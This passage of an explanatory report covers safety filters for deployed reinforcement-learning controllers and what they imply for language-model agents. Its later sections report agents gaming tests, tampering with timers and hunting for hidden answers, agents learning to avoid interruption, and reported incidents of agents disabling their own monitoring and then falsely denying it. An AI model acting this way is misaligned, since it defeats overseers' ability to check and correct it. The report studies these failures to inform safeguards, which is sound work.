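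*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a *predictive safety filter*, which plans while the equipment is running. The filter searches for a short plan that starts with the policy's proposed action, obeys every limit and ends in a state known to be safe. If no such plan exists, it changes the action as little as possible. If that also fails, it follows the rest of the previous step's plan, which already led to safety. The method needs an accurate enough model, or at least a good estimate of the model's errors, as well as a known safe state and a controller that can keep the equipment there. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated it on a simulated pendulum.

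The *Simplex architecture* switches between complete controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that switches from a high-performance controller with no guarantees to one designed to guarantee safety when the module detects an unsafe action. The safety controller can perform poorly, since it only has to keep the system safe. The design assumes that the decision module switches early enough. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that it also assumes the module and the safety controller both run in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection.

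Classic Simplex also requires engineers to verify the safety controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that step with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The deployed controllers use looser versions of these designs. On I-24, the action mask works like a shield applied before the policy chooses, and the guards like one applied afterwards, but they check only the current limits and traffic, without planning ahead. BCOOLER discards settings that its networks expect to break a limit within 15 minutes, much as a predictive filter would, but the same networks also choose the action, so one error can affect both the choice and the check. The switch back to Trane's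 rules resembles Simplex, but those rules sometimes broke the limits too. Such breaches are easier to accept in a building's cooling system than in an aircraft, because a few minutes of slightly warm water rarely hurt anyone.

### Limits nobody wrote down

All these methods enforce only the limits that someone has specified. If the specification for a crossing forbids only conflicting green lights, a shield proven to enforce it will still allow an endless red for pedestrians.

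The I-24 mask has a similar gap at the end of the corridor. In *MARVEL*, Zhang and colleagues assume the limit beyond the last sign is always 70 mph, so the mask never removes any of that sign's options. If traffic has stopped just past the sign, the policy can still choose a low limit, but the mask does not require one.

Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor can detect a violation only if the relevant information reaches it. A chiller plant's software can enforce a maximum water temperature, but it cannot enforce "no patient should be uncomfortable" without readings from the rooms or reports from the patients.

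Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against relying on a fallback to catch a policy's violations. Hobbs and colleagues similarly say a safety filter should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. If nobody wrote a limit down, only the policy's own behaviour can keep the system within it.

### What went wrong

| Kind of failure | Examples | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or conflicting specification | Chiller limits that left no permitted action | BCOOLER produced no action |
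| | Chiller limits that ruled out good actions | Comparison with Trane's rules |
| Sensor or data fault | Limits and sensors in different units | Checks of the plant's data |
| | Lost connection in Grenoble for 41% of the year | Operating records |
| Mismatch between training and site | Chiller networks that ignored the proposed action | Tests that changed one setting at a time |
| | Dübendorf model that missed afternoon heat | Measurements from other days |
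| Flattering evaluation | I-24 warnings scored with the policy's own radar | Camera data |
| | Grenoble savings based on a weak prediction | Comparison with earlier years |

Automatic checks on each action would have caught few of these failures. An empty list of actions automatically triggers a handover, but people had to find most of the other failures by comparing the controller with an independent reference, such as a second set of sensors or the old rules.

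Some data faults are hard to notice because the software fills the gaps. BCOOLER's software could replace a missing reading at a chiller plant with a recent one. The I-24 software estimates missing values from the readings it has. Both methods keep the controller running through a brief fault. But if a roadside sensor fails just as a queue forms beside it, the estimate may show traffic flowing normally.

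A controller can also become outdated as its site changes. Luo and colleagues explain that dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and that cleaning restores it immediately. During their trials, engineers also changed several times the software that turned BCOOLER's settings into commands. BCOOLER retrained every day, so it could adapt. The I-24 policy learned only in simulation, so its developers have to notice such changes themselves and release a new version.

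Luo and colleagues turned the data faults from the first plant into a checklist, which made checking the second plant's data much quicker.

### Did any policy exploit its reward?

A policy exploits its reward when it scores well in a way its designers did not want. The simulated Manchester policy that left pedestrians waiting 14 minutes is probably an example, but it never controlled a real junction.

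Among the deployed controllers, the closest candidate for exploitation is BCOOLER's use of a 47°F setting when the limit was 45°F. It counts only if the master sensor was the faulty one, which has not been proven.

The other problems have simpler explanations. CIRLEM replaced occupants' settings because its designers programmed it to, and the I-24 policy set 30 mph limits early because its designers wanted early warnings.

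No one has proven that a deployed policy exploited its reward, but this is only weak evidence that deployed policies don't. Designers often judged a controller by measures close to its reward, and a policy that exploited the reward would do well on those too.

### Trials that go unreported

Most of these failures are public because the people who built the controllers chose to describe them. Luo and colleagues are especially open about theirs. But builders also choose which trials to publish, and there are few real-world trials. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most RL applications were only simulations. A few unpublished failures could therefore change the overall conclusions.

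Selective publication can make a useless controller look good. Suppose 20 building owners test a controller that saves no energy, and chance differences in weather and occupancy give each result a standard error of 8 percentage points. Two or three owners would measure a saving of 9 per cent or more. If only those owners published their results, every available study would show a worthwhile saving. Trials that alternate controllers daily for months, as at the chiller plants, have smaller errors, so they are less vulnerable to this problem.

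Press coverage adds little independent evidence. 9to5Google and Cooling Post both reported that Google's operators can leave AI control at any time, but they were repeating Google's own statement. On I-24, Gu and Han's more independent evaluation was much less favourable than the state's report, though different assumptions explain part of the gap.

No builder reports withdrawing a controller for poor performance, but some describe disappointing results, such as DiDi's in small cities and VivaCity's journey times in Cambridge.

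Public reporting on other projects, including BCOOLER and Google's cooling controller, has stopped. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies replaced them, kept them running or lost interest. A public agency could avoid this uncertainty by committing, before a trial starts, to publish the results and the reason for any shutdown.

### Can a person step in quickly enough?

An operator's right to take over helps only if the operator notices the problem in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe an extreme case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Automatic warnings sounded in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft shouted three times over the radio. No human could have acted in time, but a collision-avoidance system overrode the pilot, levelled the wings and pulled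 up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Operators usually have more time to respond with motorway signs and chiller plants, but the controllers still make too many decisions for anyone to review each one. In the ten minutes an operator might take to notice a problem and respond, a signal policy can make up to 1,000 decisions, the I-24 signs update 20 times, and a cooling controller acts twice.

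The I-24 data suggest that ten minutes is realistic. The control centre took about nine minutes on average to record an unusual slowdown, with a standard deviation of ten minutes, though operators may have noticed some slowdowns before recording them.

People can therefore supervise these systems better through lasting settings, such as a lower speed limit during roadworks, than by judging individual actions. A building operator can also watch for slow trends, since water and rooms take time to warm up. Operators can approve every action when a controller acts only every five minutes, but Google's operators found this too much work.

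Operators can also lose skills they no longer use. They seldom have to run the equipment by hand, because the fallback is usually another automatic program, but they still need to recognise when the learned controller is choosing poorly. Google's operators practised this regularly when they carried out the controller's recommendations themselves. Operators hired after the move to direct control might never get that practice, and none of the published accounts measures whether operators' judgement has declined.

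Relying on the controller for information is also a problem because it can miss slowdowns. I-24 operators habitually treat an unexpectedly low speed limit as a sign of a crash, so they respond faster when the policy detects the slowdown. When it misses one, drivers get no warning and operators get no prompt to check for a crash.

The few staff interviews in Tennessee are almost the only field evidence on how well people supervise these controllers. None of the teams reports having run a drill, which would provide better evidence. For example, a team could freeze a sensor reading in a safe test without telling the operators, then time how long they took to notice and switch to the fallback.

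## Which lessons carry over to more capable agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as *agents* that write code, send messages and operate other software. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build training tasks for coding agents from real software projects and reward the agent when its code passes a set of tests. The tests stand in for what the developers want, much as water temperature stood in for comfort at the chiller plants.

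### What made the controllers manageable

Four features made the deployed controllers easier to supervise. Agents that write code or run a business process, such as handling refunds, only partly share these features.

| Feature | Deployed controllers | Coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of actions | Five speed limits, or 12 chiller settings | Any text or command | Short if it can only fill in a form |
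| Limits that fit in an inequality | Water at or below 45°F | Running time, spending | Size and total of refunds |
| Working fallback | The old rules | The last saved version of the code | Staff who know the job |
| Off switch out of reach | Yes | Depends on its access | Depends on its access |

The I-24 policy has only five options, so its designers could check every one before the policy acted. A coding agent's action is a piece of text, and with 95 possible characters in each position, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible 20-character commands. Many of them do the same thing, so a list of forbidden commands would always have gaps. Developers can instead give the agent a short list of tools, such as one that reads files and one that runs tests. But if one of the tools runs any code the agent writes, the number of possible actions is again very large.

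The refund agent is closer to a chiller plant. Its owner could cap each refund at $200 and cap the daily total, so that the agent couldn't pay out $10,000 in 50 refunds. Simple code can check both limits, but not a rule like "do not mislead the customer", because no sensor measures how misled a customer is.

When BCOOLER lost control of a plant, Trane's rule-based controls kept the plant running. A coding agent has no equivalent fallback, because no conventional program can finish half-written software. Developers can restore the last saved version, but this removes the agent's changes and leaves the work undone. In a business, the fallback is usually the staff who did the job before, and they can't take back emails the agent has already sent.

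No sequence of speed limits could disable the software that runs the I-24 signs, and none of the settings BCOOLER controlled moved the switch that Trane used. A coding agent, however, works by editing files and changing settings, so it might be able to disable the software that monitors it, which also consists of files and settings.

### Higher scores and worse results

A narrow controller with a flawed reward may do little harm because it can't exploit the flaw. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as policies become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each policy on a flawed reward, the *proxy*, then scored it on the true aim. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a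 factor of 100 to 10,000.

In one traffic simulation, an RL policy drove a car that had to merge onto a highway among human-driven cars. The goal was short journeys with gentle acceleration, but the proxy reward it was trained on used average speed in place of journey time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so nobody on the highway had to slow down.

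An example with invented numbers shows how this raises the score. Suppose 20 cars have 2 km to travel. If the RL car merges, all 20 drive at 60 km/h and take 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 66 km/h and take 109 seconds, while the stopped car is still on the ramp after ten minutes. Average speed rises from 60 to 62.7 km/h, but mean journey time also rises, from 120 to at least 134 seconds.

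Pan and colleagues judged 7 of the 23 policies they classified for this proxy to be problematic. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton recommend average speed as a reward for signals, so the merging result is a good reason to repeat their comparison with larger networks before relying on it.

The nine proxies had three kinds of flaw.

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True score fell in larger networks | Fell abruptly |
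|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight on a term | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure of an aim | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, but only in part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table covers so few cases that it only weakly suggests that choosing the wrong measure is more dangerous than choosing the wrong weight. A wrong weight could still do damage. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth movement did not lower the true score as networks grew, but the score did fall with longer training.

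Two of the five failures also depend on a debatable definition of the true aim, so the three traffic failures are the strongest evidence. Larger insulin policies reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their aim was to minimize the expected cost to a patient with little money. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. A richer patient might prefer the larger policy. The larger COVID policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse only because the true aim included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a crisis.

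The abrupt drops matter for testing. A designer who tried several small networks and saw the true score hold steady would have had little warning that a slightly larger one would strand a car. Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the aim wouldn't have been enough either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the simulations where the true score fell. (The merging example was an exception.)

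Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the traffic policy could control acceleration. With finer control, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true score fell. A coarse list of actions, like the five speed limits on I-24, makes each action easier to check, and it may therefore also limit the harm from a flawed reward.

Researchers have tried to detect bad policies by comparing each one's choices with those of a smaller, trusted policy, much as the chiller team compared BCOOLER with Trane's rules. For each detection method, they calculated the chance that it would rate a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best result was 88.9 per cent, but every method they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. An improved policy can differ from the trusted one as much as an exploit does, so a large difference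 doesn't show that a policy is bad.

### Exploits in language-model agents

Researchers have since found many examples outside simulated traffic, in language-model agents. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recounts that in 2025 the evaluator METR reported models that exploited visible tests, used cached answers or tampered with the timer that measured their performance.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models took such shortcuts, and found rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 completed more of the tasks than GPT-4o (88.5 per cent against 79.5 per cent) and took shortcuts less often (0 per cent against 0.9 per cent). So a more capable model doesn't necessarily exploit its reward more often.

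Training may matter more than scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with additional RL training, and V3's exploit rate was only 0.6 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this comparison as suggestive because it covers one family of models, and does not infer a general effect of scale.

R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 also tried to change the constraints of some tasks to succeed, especially in harder versions. BCOOLER could look for settings that satisfied a 45°F limit but couldn't change the limit.

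Gui tested newer coding agents on unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak, but nearly every model tried to recover them. The agents searched the project's history for the official fix, and some also looked elsewhere on the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, which may be one reason the benchmark's exploit rates are so much lower. Gui also counted attempts that could not have succeeded.

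Researchers disagree about the cause. Gui argues that agents learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. If so, developers could remove much of the problem by repairing those environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that exploitation is inherent in optimising a proxy with a capable model, so some would remain after the repairs. The DeepSeek comparison fits both explanations. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one in leaky environments and one in sealed ones, and compare them on new tasks.

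Agents may also need a legitimate way to stop. BCOOLER could hand control back to Trane's rules when its limits conflicted. A coding agent that faces a faulty test may only be able to exploit the fault or fail. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) examines giving agents a channel for reporting the fault instead.

### When an agent learns to avoid interruption

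The I-24 policy finished learning before it reached the road, so it couldn't learn anything from operators' interventions. An agent that keeps learning could.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, these interventions reduce the average value of a trip from 1 to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

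In another of their examples, an agent avoids a place where people can interrupt it. It earns 1 per step by passing through that place, or 0.9 by staying away. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the two choices are worth 2 and 1.8 in total. But if people interrupt at least half the time and an interrupted step earns nothing, passing through is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account will stay away.

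Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on a detail of the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, update their estimates much as Lyft's dispatch system does, but towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually follows

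Suppose the reward is 1, the discount γ is 0.9, and the best next action is worth 10, but a person forces the agent to stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning updates towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, as if the agent had been free to continue. Sarsa updates towards 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so it learns to avoid situations in which people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extend the result, in deterministic environments, to an ideal agent that no real computer could run.

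The Q-learning proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every state forever. Some of those actions may destroy a chiller or a company's database. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, so the proof does not cover the failures that Pan and colleagues studied.

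The agent must also occasionally ignore the stop button while it learns, because a button that always worked could keep it from exploring. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the agent ignores up to a fraction c/ln t of the stops at decision t, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the limit is about 7 per cent after a million decisions, which would take nine and a half years at one decision every five minutes. A smaller c would lower the limit but also slow exploration.

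Teams of agents raise a further problem because an agent may learn from the others' interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes a different definition of safe interruptibility for teams.

An agent that ignores interruptions when it learns also loses the information they could provide, as CIRLEM did when occupants in Grenoble rejected its settings. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats an interruption as information. In its model, a robot's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

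Suppose the plan is worth 10 if the person would like it and −15 if not, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly will stop only bad plans. The table shows the robot's expected payoff and how often the person can be wrong before the robot does better by acting immediately.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act immediately | Let the person decide | Error rate at which the two are equal |
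|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 39% |
| 98% | 9.5 | 9.8 | 3% |

The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes a person can make before letting them decide stops being optimal. If the robot is certain, letting the person decide is optimal only if they never make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this isn't always bad, because a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

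The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as evidence about the plan. If the robot expects the person to press the switch at random, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. The basic game also covers only a single decision and includes no penalty for waiting for an answer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any belief the robot may hold and any pattern of human error, and finds the original paper's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

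Neither result covers a coding agent whose reward depends only on passing tests. If someone stops the agent halfway, the tests fail and it gets no reward, so it has an incentive to carry on. That reward also doesn't make the agent uncertain about whether people still want the tests to pass.

### Human control before the task

Developers can also put the priority in writing. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the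 draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Putting human control first sets a fixed order of priority, like the one in Glad and colleagues' lift controller. That controller can move on to its next aim once it meets a target, but human control has no equivalent target. An agent that put human control strictly first might ask permission for every step, which would be too much work for its supervisors. An agent that asks less often has to judge for itself when a person would object.

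Two incidents OpenAI reported in October 2026 show how that judgement can fail. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened internal safety monitoring during coding work. Both considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI suggests this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation yet. It is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring and trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

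A ranking alone might not have prevented this, because the agents interpreted the change as one a person had allowed. A more specific rule could require explicit approval for any change to monitoring. Denying the agents access to the monitoring software would be safer still, since it wouldn't depend on how they interpret an instruction. The false denial is a separate concern. A chiller controller can produce a misleading reading, but operators don't ask it what it did and rely on the answer.

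OpenAI's models had already hacked another company, Hugging Face, without human direction earlier in 2026, and ABC News reports that OpenAI has found several similar cases since. OpenAI also did not disclose that its agents had written to outside websites until researchers published a report on it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

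### Do the safeguards transfer?

One view is that the safeguards on deployed controllers transfer directly to more capable agents. A spending cap works on a small network or a large language model, provided the software can't change the cap. In Gui's sealed environment, agents looked for the answers but couldn't get them. Authority can also be granted in stages. A company could let an agent draft refunds before letting it issue them, just as Google's cooling software gave advice before it took control. The company could also require a manager's approval to restore the agent's access after an incident, much like Trane's switch.

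Learning from failures also carries over. Much as the chiller team made a checklist of data faults, OpenAI built tests from its agents' real failures and found that improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped them follow those instructions.

The opposing view is that these safeguards worked because the controllers were narrow. The I-24 mask could be complete because the policy had only five options. BCOOLER chose among the settings it was given and did not otherwise look for gaps in its constraints. Earlier OpenAI models also tended to stop when they met a restriction, but IT Brief New Zealand reports that a newer one kept pursuing its goal and looked for ways around the restriction. Safeguards that have worked for years on controllers that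 never tested them may therefore fail on an agent that does.

The abrupt changes in behaviour that Pan and colleagues found add to this concern, because good behaviour in a weaker system may not predict how a stronger one will behave. But the low exploit rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 show that exploitation doesn't have to rise with capability, so the concern doesn't prove that every safeguard will fail.

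Each view is right about a different kind of safeguard. Keeping the off switch and the permissions out of an agent's reach should work for any agent if the barrier is strong enough, and it matters more as agents become more capable. Checking every action against a complete list of limits works only for narrow jobs. A company can keep some of the benefit of these checks by dividing a broad job into narrow ones. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours this direction, describing systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and operate within limits. But a person or another program must then coordinate the narrow jobs, and a coordinating program may need the broad access that the division was meant to avoid.

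When an agent changes substantially, its operator has to start again with limited permissions and expand them in stages. Vanderbilt tests each I-24 release for a month without giving it control of the signs, and a company skips that test if it gives a new model the old one's permissions on the first day. Vanderbilt's trial covers about 20 weekday rush hours on the same road, whereas a more capable agent's next task may be unlike any in its trial period, and a new model may attempt things its predecessor never did.
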